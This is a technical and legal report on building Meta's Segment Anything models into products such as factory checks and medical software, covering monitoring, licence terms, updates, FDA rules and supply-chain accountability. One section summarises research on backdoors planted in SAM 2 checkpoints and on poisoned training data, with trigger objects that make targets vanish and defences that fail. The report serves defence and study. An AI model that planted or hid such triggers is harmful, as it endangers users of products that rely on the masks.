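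Checking the 670 flags would also take a person more than five and a half hours a day, at 30 seconds each. Because almost three in four flags are false, the person may start dismissing them quickly, which would let more bad masks through.

The factory could flag fewer masks by changing the threshold. If the check then caught 70% of bad masks and flagged 1% of good ones, it would flag 238 masks, 140 of them bad, but it would miss 60 bad masks instead of 20. The better setting depends on the consequences of a bad mask, so a factory that sorts bolts might choose differently from one that packs medicines.

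The 20 missed masks are hard to find. If staff inspect a random 100 of the masks that passed each day, they will find a bad one about every five days. They still need these inspections, because the flags alone can't show how many bad masks the check misses.

### Checks that share the model's blind spots

A second check helps only if it catches bad masks that the first one misses. Suppose it also catches 90% of bad masks. If its misses are unrelated to the first check's, it will find 18 of the remaining 20, and two will pass. If both checks fail on the same masks, all 20 will still pass, and the second check may add hundreds of false alarms.

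Checks are more likely to fail together when they use the same image encoder. SAM computes its mask and its predicted IoU from the same image features. Zhou and colleagues' uncertainty component also uses features from SAM 2's encoder, which they left unchanged during training. If the encoder represents a glass bottle and the table behind it almost identically, a component that uses only those features may be unable to detect that the outline is wrong.

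Reverse classification accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem, even if it uses SAM 2 to check masks from SAM 2. When the encoder can't represent an object well, SAM 2 should also do badly on the older images, and comparing its results with the experts' masks will show the errors. But the check may then also flag good masks of that object.

The safest monitors use information that the segmentation model doesn't. A depth camera can show that what the model marked as one object has two surfaces at different heights. A scale can show that a robot has picked up two parts instead of one. In a hospital, a clinician's review can also catch errors, though clinicians tend to keep part of an error when they start from the software's outline. Measurements from outside the image are often simple and cheap, and a weakness in SAM's encoder can't affect them.

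### Detecting drift and choosing a fallback

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the images after release. It can happen when a lamp ages, a supplier changes the colour of its packaging, or a technician updates a scanner's settings. Software can check for drift without reference masks by comparing recent images and outputs with those from the original tests. Useful quantities to compare include brightness, sharpness, the size and number of masks, predicted IoU and the share of masks flagged.

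A change in these quantities doesn't prove that masks have become worse. A factory that starts making larger bottles will get larger masks, all of which may be correct. It is more dangerous to underestimate a real problem, which can happen when people watch only the number of flags. If a new camera raises the share of bad masks in the factory from 2% to 10%, and the check now catches only half of them, the number of flags rises by about 40%, from 670 to 950, while the number of missed bad masks rises from 20 to 500.

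Factory-wide totals can also hide a local fault. If one of 20 cameras starts producing twice as many bad masks, its flags rise from about 34 to 42 a day. That increase is within one camera's normal daily variation and too small to notice in the factory total of 670. Staff could notice it only if the software counted each camera's flags separately, and even then they would need several days of data.

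A more accurate model may not be better at detecting unfamiliar images. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) found that models with a higher mean IoU tended to be worse at recognising images unlike their training data. It tested models trained on a street-scene dataset, before SAM was common, so the finding may not apply to SAM. An integrator can include unsuitable images in its tests to check whether the software flags them.

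When the software raises an alarm, it needs something safe to do next. The right fallback depends on the product:

- A robot can take another picture from a different angle, choose another object, or leave the bin for a person.
- A laboratory can keep the image but leave its measurement out of the results until someone checks it. It should report how many it left out, because difficult images may come mostly from one group of samples.
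- Medical software can ask a clinician to draw the outline from scratch, without showing the doubtful one.
- A vehicle can't simply stop producing masks, so it may need to slow down and rely on other sensors.

A fallback also needs enough capacity. If staff can inspect 700 masks a day, they can handle the normal 670 flags but not the 950 that follow the camera change. The integrator has to decide in advance whether to hold the excess masks, stop the production line or let the masks pass without inspection. If the software lets them pass after a time limit, the factory loses the protection of inspection when more masks are bad.

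### What a log needs to contain

After a failure, engineers need to find out which stage caused it. A log that holds only the final mask or measurement won't tell them, because several different errors can produce the same result. Whatever the law requires, a useful log would contain:

- the original image, with the time, the camera or scanner and its settings;
- every box from the detector and its confidence score, including boxes that the software discarded;
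- the exact prompt, the thresholds and a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint file;
- all of SAM's candidate masks, their predicted IoU scores and the one that the software chose;
- the result of each automatic check, and any change that a person made;
- the output of each later program, and what finally happened.

With this record, engineers can follow the error from one stage to the next:

| What the log shows | Where the error probably began |
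|---|---|
| No box near the object | Detector |
| A good box that the software discarded | Detection threshold |
| A good box, but only bad candidate masks | SAM, or a poor image |
| A good candidate mask that the software didn't choose | Rule for choosing between masks |
| A good final mask, but a wrong measurement | Later program |

Discarded results show whether an error came from a weakness in a model or a bad decision by the integrator. If an object is missing from the final output but the detector found it with a confidence of 0.29, just below the threshold of 0.30, the integrator may only need to lower the threshold. If the detector produced no box for the object, the integrator may need a different detector.

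The original image lets engineers rerun the pipeline and use oracle substitution. A compressed copy may not reproduce the failure, since compression can change a mask. Storage is manageable for many products. At 2 megabytes per image, the factory's 10,000 daily images take up 20 gigabytes.

Saving only flagged images would be cheaper, but it would lose the 20 bad masks that the check missed. The factory could instead keep every image until customers have had time to report problems, then delete all but the flagged images and a random sample. A hospital would also have to protect patients' privacy, so it might keep the full images on its own computers and send the integrator only the scores, settings and software versions. The integrator could then notice that failures had increased, but would need the hospital's help to find out why.

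## The SAM 3 release: licence terms, updates and tampered copies

A company that builds SAM 3 into a robot gets a checkpoint and a licence, but not the specification, warranty and support that usually come with a part such as a camera. The SAM License, which Meta last updated on 19 November 2025, lets anyone use, copy and modify the model free of charge and doesn't rule out commercial use, but Meta makes no promise about how well the model works.

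### What the licence gives and what it asks for

Under clause 3, Meta supplies the model and any output, which would include every mask, "as is". It gives no warranty that the model is fit for a particular purpose and makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate. Under clause 2, Meta has no duty to support the model, so it does not have to fix faults that users report.

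Clause 4 excludes Meta's liability for direct and indirect losses, including in claims based on negligence or product liability, even if Meta had been told that such losses were possible. Clause 3 makes an exception for warranties that the law requires. Clause 4 has no such exception, though courts may still refuse to enforce parts of it.

The most unusual term for an integrator is the indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's costs. Under clause 5, users must protect Meta against any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" their use or distribution of the model. If a patient sued both a software company and Meta over a badly outlined tumour, the software company would have to cover Meta's costs as well as its own under the licence, which makes no exception for a fault in SAM 3 itself. A lawyer might argue that the indemnity covers only patent and copyright disputes, because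 it appears under the heading "Intellectual Property", straight after a sentence about infringement lawsuits, but its wording is much broader.

Meta released SAM and SAM 2 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The main differences are:

| | Apache 2.0 (SAM and SAM 2) | SAM License (SAM 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None, unless the law or a written agreement requires one | None, unless the law requires one |
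| Whose liability it excludes | Every contributor's | Meta's and its affiliates' |
| Indemnity | Only for a warranty or other obligation that a redistributor chooses to offer | Any third-party claim related to use or distribution |
| Forbidden uses | None listed | Activities under US arms-export rules, and uses that trade controls prohibit |
| Passing on a fine-tuned model | Own terms allowed for the changes | Only under the SAM License |
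| Changing the terms | Not possible for a copy already received | Meta may change them with immediate effect |

The lack of a warranty is therefore nothing new. The broad indemnity, the forbidden uses and the changeable terms are.

The list of prohibited uses includes military purposes, nuclear industries, espionage, and guns or illegal weapons. The grammar makes it unclear whether the clause covers all nuclear work, including a robot that inspects a civil power station, or only work that trade controls already prohibit. The list does not ban surgery, driving or other uses where a bad mask could injure someone. Another clause forbids users to "reverse engineer" the model or discover its underlying components. This could be read to cover a researcher tracing a failure through the image encoder, although Meta publishes the code and permits modifications.

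An integrator owns the changes it makes by fine-tuning, but it may distribute the resulting model only under the SAM License. Anyone who uses any part of the model accepts the license, so a hospital that runs the fine-tuned model would also promise to indemnify Meta. The hospital's supplier gets less protection, because clause 4 mentions only Meta and its affiliates.

Meta can terminate the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The clauses on warranty, liability and governing law still apply after termination. The indemnity isn't among them, so it's unclear whether a former user would have to pay for a claim about something that happened before then.

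### Meta's role in medical research

Meta describes its role in medical research much as the licence does. In an announcement about academic partnerships, Meta reports giving researchers funding and access to models including SAM 3. It describes the researchers as "independently adapting our models for their own investigational research" and calls all the featured work early-stage. In one project, a team at Louisiana State University is using SAM 3 and several other models in a virtual-reality system that coaches medical staff through procedures.

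The word "independently" is used even where researchers have fairly close relationships with Meta. One of the featured researchers, at Columbia University, partnered with Meta to adapt the company's DINO image models to pictures of cells. In another announcement, Meta promises five US universities a total of $2 million and "direct researcher collaboration".

In one project from that second announcement, an infant's safety could depend on a mask. Eyes-On, also at Louisiana State University, is developing a camera system to detect when an infant's breathing tube has come out of place. These infants can't cry for help, and staff can't always watch them. The team is exploring SAM models for tracking and has published a proof of concept.

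If a company turned Eyes-On into a product under the standard licence, that company alone would have to decide whether SAM tracked the tube well enough. But Meta would have supported the research and known exactly what it was for, unlike a developer unaware of how its model is used. The licence allows signed changes, so the partners may have separate agreements with Meta. Neither announcement explains who would tell the hospital if Meta later found a fault in the model.

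### Why an update can break a working product

Meta calls SAM 3.1 a "drop-in replacement" for SAM 3, but in their installation instructions, Carion and colleagues tell users to fetch the latest code and reinstall it first. Meta's download page offers no version of SAM 3.1 for Transformers, a popular library that can load SAM 3. An integrator that uses this library would have to change its own program to switch.

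The same page says tracking is faster "without sacrificing accuracy" and reports better results on six of seven benchmarks for following objects through a video. But the score fell by two points on LVVIS, a benchmark where the model has to find the objects as well as follow them.

Equal average accuracy wouldn't mean equal results either. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on model updates, calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between them:

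$$\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy} = \frac{\text{positive flips} - \text{negative flips}}{\text{all images}}$$

Suppose a model produces a usable mask for 9,500 of 10,000 images both before and after an update, so its success rate stays at 95%. If both versions fail on the same 500 images, the update doesn't change which images work. If they share only half of their failures, 250 images that used to work now fail, and 250 others start to work. If their failures are unrelated, about 475 images change in each direction.

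Published flip rates may not be directly comparable, because researchers calculate them in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides negative flips by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right. In the example with 250 flips, the rates are 2.5% and 2.6%. If the old model was right only 40% of the time, a rate of 10% by the first method would be 25% by the second.

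Negative flips occur in many kinds of update. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them prevalent across a standard set of language tasks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that they can also appear when developers keep the training data and change only the network, and that an updated model can lose robustness to adversarial perturbations on particular images. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found flips after developers added training data, even though overall accuracy improved. An integrator retraining its own version of SAM on new images is in a similar situation.

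None of these experiments tested SAM 3, and no one appears to have published an image-by-image comparison of SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. Updates to SAM probably cause flips too, but nobody outside Meta can say how many without running both versions.

A model update that improves the masks can also cause errors in a product that uses them. Suppose a laboratory finds that its model makes every vessel's radius one pixel too large, so it sets its software to subtract one pixel from each radius. If a new version of the model draws the vessels correctly, the software will still subtract the pixel. A vessel with a radius of 10 pixels will then measure 9, and its calculated flow capacity will be 34% too low.

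### Version pinning and regression tests

Version pinning means fixing the exact version of each component so that nothing changes until the integrator decides it should. For a SAM pipeline, this includes the checkpoint, the code that runs it, the supporting libraries, the prompts and the thresholds. For example, the instructions for *SAM3.1 Plant Few-Shot*, an experimental model that outlines plants, give the exact revision of Meta's code and the SAM 3.1 file that users need to load first. An integrator should also keep its own copy of that file, since the owner of a download page can replace or remove it.

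A regression test, run before an update, compares the old and new versions on each image, rather than only comparing their overall accuracy. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* suggests using either the usual development data or a collection of critical cases. A robot company might include every object its robot has dropped, and a hospital might include the smallest tumours in its scans.

Masks are rarely just right or wrong, so the integrator has to decide which changes matter. With an IoU cutoff of 0.80, a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 counts as a negative flip, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.81 doesn't. It is usually better to set a tolerance for changes in the final output, such as the grip position or the measured width.

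The comparison can start without reference masks. Both versions can run on images from the live product while only the old one controls it, and people then inspect the images where the two disagree. This finds changes with little effort but misses errors that both versions make.

A small test can miss flips because they are rare. *No Universal Signal* found no signal that reliably predicted flips across updates of language models, so it may not be possible to predict which images will flip and check only those.

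An integrator that retrains its own model can also mix the weights of the old and new models, a method described in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. In the paper's experiments, mixing cut negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the accuracy gained from retraining. Those experiments used language tasks, so the method still needs testing on masks.

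A pinned checkpoint keeps its known weaknesses, and pinning doesn't stop the legal terms from changing. Meta can change the SAM License with immediate effect, provided the new version is "similar in spirit", and a company accepts the change by continuing to use the model. A factory could therefore run the same file for five years under several versions of the licence.

### Copies from other sources

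Many people get SAM 3.1 from sources other than Meta. In late August 2026, Meta's page showed 79,176 downloads over the previous month. Comfy-Org, which repackages models for the image-editing program ComfyUI, showed 153,890 for its copy. These counts include repeated and automatic downloads, so they don't show how many people use each copy. One ComfyUI add-on automatically downloads the model from an unofficial mirror run by another publisher, AEmotionStudio, and tries Meta's page only if that fails.

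Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with these copies, but each one adds a person or organisation that could change the weights, by mistake or on purpose.

A backdoor planted in the weights shows only when a chosen trigger is in the image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied tampered versions of SAM 2 in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*. Their backdoor made the model return an empty mask for the prompted object whenever the trigger appeared. The table gives results for their most effective version on DAVIS, a set of short videos. Quality, measured on videos without the trigger, combines overlap and edge accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

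| Prompt | Quality, clean model | Quality, tampered model | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.526 | 0.411 | 95.3% |
| Box | 0.729 | 0.583 | 94.1% |
| Mask | 0.740 | 0.643 | 66.1% |

More detailed prompts gave some protection, probably because a mask of the object in the first frame makes the object harder for the model to miss. Ordinary objects also worked as triggers. With point prompts, adding a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball to the video made the target disappear in 91 to 94% of frames. Four other models from the SAM 2 family, including two for medical images, were also vulnerable.

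The paper describes normal performance as largely preserved, which is fair in comparison with older backdoor methods. But quality on DAVIS was 0.10 to 0.15 lower than the clean model's, a loss that an integrator could notice if it had tested a genuine copy on similar videos. On LVOS, a set of longer videos, there was no loss with mask prompts, so a good score on ordinary images is weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean.

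Making the model draw a particular wrong shape was harder, as it seems to be with adversarial perturbations. With point prompts, the masks' overlap with the researchers' target shape averaged only 42%.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the checkpoint, by slipping altered images and labels into a dataset that someone else trains on. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, tested this on SAM with three aims:

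- With the trigger present, the mask changed shape, size or position in 91.3% of attempts.
- The mask disappeared in 90.8%.
- The model drew a mask where there was no object in 91.7%.

The paper gives no scores for how well the poisoned SAM worked on clean images. It does give them for older models trained on driving scenes, and the poisoned versions worked nearly as well as the unpoisoned ones. The trigger made the poisoned versions label cars as road 94% of the time, but trains only 1% of the time. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to how few trains the training data contained.

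### Defences that left the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on an integrator's own trusted images may not remove a backdoor. Zhang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one tampered SAM 2 on clean data equal to 10% of the original training set. The trigger then worked slightly more often than before, 97.8% of the time with point prompts and 98.4% with box prompts. The model's mean IoU on ordinary videos with point prompts also rose from 0.556 to 0.784, which a company might take as a reason to trust the model.

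They also tried removing parts of the network, correcting its internal features, and using two methods to detect suspicious data or inputs. Across all five defences, the trigger still worked 89 to 98% of the time with point and box prompts.

In *Poisoning the Pixels*, fine-tuning on clean data helped more. It cut the rate at which the attack made the model label cars as road from 94% to 53%, still far too high for a vehicle. Methods for detecting triggered images mostly did little better than guessing. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested six defences, but only on older models, not on SAM.

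These results show that an integrator can't rely on testing or fine-tuning to make an untrusted file safe. They don't measure how common tampered checkpoints are, because both teams planted the backdoors themselves. Checks that don't use the model, such as a reading from a scale, can still help.

### What hashes, signatures and parts lists prove

Confirming that a file is the one Meta released is much easier than searching its weights for a backdoor. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called its hash. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If an integrator's copy has the same hash as Meta's file, the two are almost certainly identical.

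The integrator has to get the correct hash from a source it trusts, because anyone who can replace the file on a mirror can also replace the hash shown beside it.

A digital signature adds information about the source. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved that exact file. It doesn't show that the key hadn't been stolen or that the model works well.

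Neither method helps much with a converted copy. *SAM 3.1 Multiplex* is a release of smaller versions that store many of the weights with less precision. Their hashes must differ from Meta's, even if the converter worked honestly from a genuine file. The publisher reports that spot checks of one of the files produced masks "very close" to those of a more precise version, but such checks would be unlikely to include a secret trigger. An integrator that needs a smaller model can avoid this uncertainty by doing its own conversion of Meta's file.

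A bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their versions, suppliers and licences. ScanCode LicenseDB's *SAM License 2025-11-19* (2025) provides an identifier for the licence that companies can use in such a list, and classifies the licence as "Proprietary Free". The date in the identifier is useful because Meta may change the terms.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
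|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to a known one | Whether the known file is safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether the developer's training data was clean |
| Bill of materials | Which products are listed as containing a component | Whether the list is complete and true |

Hashes, signatures and parts lists would not detect a backdoor planted through poisoned training data. If Meta unknowingly trained on such data, the official checkpoint would contain the backdoor, and its hash, signature and parts-list entries would all still be correct. The records would still be valuable after someone discovered the problem, because companies could use them to find the affected products within hours instead of testing each one.

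### Who should be responsible for the shared part?

There are two main accounts of who should be responsible. In the first, the integrator should carry most of the responsibility because it knows how the model will be used. A ragged outline does no harm in a shopping app but could matter a great deal in an operating theatre, and Meta can't set one standard for both. The integrator also controls the rest of the pipeline and earns money from the product. If Meta had to pay for every failure of a free model, it might stop releasing the weights, which would leave integrators less able to inspect and adapt the model.

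In the second account, the developer should bear more responsibility because only it can properly repair the component all the products share. If SAM's encoder has a flaw, dozens of integrators might each pay to discover it, and most could only work around it. The experiments with adversarial perturbations support this, since retraining the layers after SAM 3's encoder recovered only about two points of lost accuracy.

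Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that several organisations jointly produce the result and each can see only part of the chain, so looking for one responsible party misses how these systems work. They call the limit of what each organisation can see its "accountability horizon". Meta may see no further than the download page, and a hospital may see no further than the company that sold it the software.

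*Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) reports a similar problem, based on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power, their skills or their job. They believed some of this work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but the SAM License makes it easy to adopt. Meta leaves the integrator to judge suitability, and the integrator may in turn regard the encoder as Meta's responsibility.

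Later research gives the second account some support. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), found that design choices in a base model affected the models that others fine-tuned from it. They also found that explanations could lose accuracy as they passed along the chain, so sharing more information isn't a complete solution.

The two accounts disagree more about who should pay when something goes wrong than about who should do the work. An integrator can reasonably be held responsible for a threshold it set badly or a mirror it never checked. It is much harder to justify holding it responsible for a flaw in the encoder that it had no practical way to find or repair, yet the indemnity in the SAM License does not distinguish between the two cases.

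Some of the steps that only Meta can take would require little effort. With each new version, Meta could publish a signed hash, the results for individual test images and a list of known failures. It could also warn users about a serious fault, since it collects contact details from everyone who downloads SAM 3.1 from its official page. The licence doesn't require Meta to do any of this, and a warning sent to those contacts would miss people who got the model only from a mirror.

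## US law: medical-device rules and liability for components

Under US device regulation, the company that makes a finished medical product is responsible for every component in it, including a model it downloaded for free. It is less clear whether an injured patient could also win damages from the model's developer, partly because courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

Suppose a company called Marlow fine-tunes SAM 3 on CT scans and sells hospitals software that outlines tumours and measures their diameters. Oncologists use such measurements to judge whether a treatment is working. Under RECIST, a widely used set of rules, tumours have progressed if their combined diameter has grown by at least 20% and at least 5 mm. If a patient's only tumour grows from 50 mm to 61 mm, an increase of 22%, but Marlow's software measures it as 59 mm, an increase of only 18%, the patient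 may stay on a drug that has stopped working.

Marlow's software is a medical device because Marlow sells it to guide treatment. SAM 3 alone is not one, because Meta doesn't offer it for that purpose. The FDA applied the same principle to generative AI in an August 2026 discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

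### A free download as a supplied part

Since 2 February 2026, device makers have had to follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires a maker to evaluate its suppliers in proportion to the risk their parts create, and to check the parts it receives.

A model downloaded for free probably counts as a supplied part. The previous US rule covered anything "purchased or otherwise received", according to a footnote in FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023). In *Quality Management System Regulation*, FDA describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar.

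Meta has no matching duty. Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) explains that the FDA declined to extend the regulation to component manufacturers, although a device maker can require its suppliers by contract to meet the standard. Marlow's only contract with Meta is the SAM License, under which Meta offers no warranty or support. Marlow can't send auditors to Meta or insist on advance notice of changes, so it has to rely mainly on its own tests.

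FDA inspectors may now read supplier audit reports, which they could not do under the old rule, and King & Spalding lists purchasing and change control among the six areas the new inspections cover. Marlow's supplier file for Meta would hold a licence, a record of the exact checkpoint and Marlow's own test results, but no audit. That may be enough if the tests are thorough, though the rule wasn't written with downloaded neural networks in mind.

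### What the FDA asks about off-the-shelf software

The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software covers generally available components whose development the device maker doesn't fully control. It states that the maker "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety and performance. SAM 3 seems to fit the definition, although the FDA's examples are operating systems and printer libraries. The guidance recommends that a maker answer several questions, some of which are easy for Marlow and some of which are not:

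| The FDA's question | What Marlow could answer about SAM 3 |
|---|---|
| What is the component, and which version is it? | Meta's SAM 3, with the release date, code revision and hash of the checkpoint |
| Why is it appropriate, and what are its limits? | Marlow's test results, and Meta's warning that the model struggles with medical terms and unusual kinds of image |
| How do you know it works? | Marlow's tests on CT scans, since Meta's own tests had other purposes |
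| Is there a current list of bugs? | Marlow's own list, because Meta has no duty to keep one |
| How will you keep out incorrect versions? | A check of the file's hash whenever the software starts |

On the last question, the FDA suggests that a device should ideally warn the operator and shut down safely if it finds the wrong version.

If a failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, Marlow would also have to show that Meta's development methods were appropriate and that someone will maintain the component. Meta has described in a paper how it trained SAM 3, but hasn't promised to maintain it. Marlow could offer to do some of the maintenance itself because it has the code and weights, which it wouldn't have if it rented access to a closed model.

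Fine-tuning makes the guidance harder to apply. Marlow uses an operating system unmodified, but fine-tuning changes SAM 3's weights, so the finished model is partly Meta's work and partly Marlow's. The sensible course is to document the original checkpoint as off-the-shelf software and the fine-tuning as Marlow's own development. The guidance isn't binding, so Marlow may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law.

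The FDA is considering a "master file" scheme that could fill the gaps in the table. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a model developer could send confidential information to the agency without becoming responsible for any particular device. Device makers could then refer to this file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the sources of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Meta's incentive would be especially weak because it earns nothing directly from Marlow's use of SAM 3.

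### Evidence for clearance

Software like Marlow's usually reaches the market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. Clearance is less demanding than the full approval that the highest-risk devices need.

Marlow can't rely on Meta's benchmark results. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says that a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model by itself. Marlow therefore has to test every step from scan to diameter measurement, including the prompt and any correction by the radiologist.

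A good Dice score wouldn't show that the diameters are right. In its 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, the FDA asks makers of software that takes measurements from images to report bias and precision. A constant bias might not change the conclusion for this patient. If the software made every diameter 2 mm too short, it would report growth from 48 mm to 59 mm, or 23%, which is still above the 20% threshold.

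In the original example, the software misses the progression because only the second measurement is too short. Marlow should therefore test pairs of scans from the same patient, including pairs from different scanners.

It should also use scans that SAM 3 has never seen. Innolitics warns that a foundation model's enormous training set can contain a public benchmark without anyone noticing, which would inflate the results. Private scans from several hospitals would be safer.

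### Updates that the FDA agrees to in advance

A device maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a predetermined change control plan lets it make certain changes without one. According to Knobbe Martens, the plan sets out what the maker will change and how it will assess the result. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and its current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

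Marlow might plan to retrain its model every year on scans from new machines. It could promise to replace the current version only if the new one's average signed error in diameter stays within 0.5 mm and no more than 2% of test patients move to the wrong RECIST category.

Replacing the encoder is harder to plan for. Marlow could write a plan for moving to SAM 3.1, which it can already test, but it could hardly write one for a future model whose design nobody outside Meta has seen.

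Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering what to do when a foundation model's developer makes the change. The options range from a note in the device maker's records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Changes by the developer are a bigger problem for a product that sends scans to a model on another company's servers, where the model could change suddenly, than for Marlow, whose copy of SAM 3 stays the same until Marlow replaces it.

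### The unfinished guidance on monitoring

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from design to maintenance. The 67-page document covers risk, data and the user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025) and recommends what makers should include in their applications (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put it on the B-list, meaning the agency would finish it if resources allowed. The FDA has since moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

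The FDA has asked for ideas on how to monitor AI medical devices in use. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* covers an earlier request. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that a radiology company might respond by describing automatic alerts for changes in the data, combined with periodic review by radiologists.

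The August 2026 discussion paper goes further and asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat their original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, or watch for drift. The paper is about generative AI, which may not include a model that only draws masks, but Marlow would face the same choice between evidence gathered before sale and evidence gathered afterwards.

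Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, supports the trade, which would save device makers money. It argues that a study before release captures one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar trade for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. She also notes that the quality regulation requires new verification after a design change, but performance can drift even when the design stays the same.

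The trade is harder to justify for tumour measurement than Innolitics suggests. Patients would be exposed to errors that monitoring had not yet found, and a 2 mm error is easy to miss in a routine review. To catch such errors, clinicians would have to measure a sample of tumours before seeing Marlow's outlines.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it does not communicate even the agency's proposed expectations. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, but Covington thinks this could take months or years.

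### Cleared devices that use foundation models

There appears to be no official count of cleared devices that use foundation models. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them without generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. In 2025, the agency said it would explore ways to label those that contain foundation models. Until such labels exist, any count depends on how manufacturers describe their products.

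The company a2z Radiology AI has three cleared devices that it says are based on a foundation model. Together they check abdominal CT scans for 26 findings and move urgent cases up the radiologist's list. The imaging chain SimonMed said in a December 2026 company statement, carried by Business News This Week, that the software was already running on live scans. Foundation models have therefore reached routine care, but for triage rather than for measuring tumours. Aidoc, another radiology company, says some of its cleared triage tools are based on its own foundation model.

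Two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation speeds up development and review but doesn't permit a company to sell the device.

No public clearance summary appears to name SAM, SAM 2 or SAM 3. This is weak evidence that no cleared device contains one of them. The device's maker writes the summary and can describe its software as a "deep-learning algorithm" without naming the model it is based on, so a hospital that wants to know has to ask the supplier.

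### Reporting injuries and malfunctions

Marlow must tell the FDA within 30 days if it learns that its software may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if Marlow has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Meta has no reporting duty because it doesn't sell SAM 3 as a device.

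A wrong outline can easily fall outside these rules. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If Marlow's specification limits only the average error, one bad measurement doesn't plainly breach it. A radiologist who corrects the outline may never mention the error. If nobody corrects it and the patient's cancer grows, people are unlikely to suspect the software, because cancer often grows even without such an error.

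In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI, drawn from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device reports. They judged that 108 reports might relate to the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell.

A February 2026 Reuters investigation that used the same database covered TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving TruDi after its maker added AI in 2021, compared with eight before. The reports are unconfirmed, and the company that now owns TruDi said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury. Reuters also described a report that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, had mislabelled fetal structures. Neither product is known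 to use a SAM-family model.

The rise in reports about TruDi is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't give a failure rate because the database doesn't show how many operations used the system. Growing sales or publicity can also increase the number of reports.

Such reports rarely identify the component that failed. They name the finished device and its maker, and the person who noticed the problem usually doesn't know which model the device contains. Even the manufacturer may be unable to tell which component was at fault. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about third-party models makes it difficult to attribute particular errors to the device itself. If five companies built products on SAM 3 and each reported one similar failure, the database would show the failures as problems with five unrelated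 devices.

### When a supplier is liable for a component

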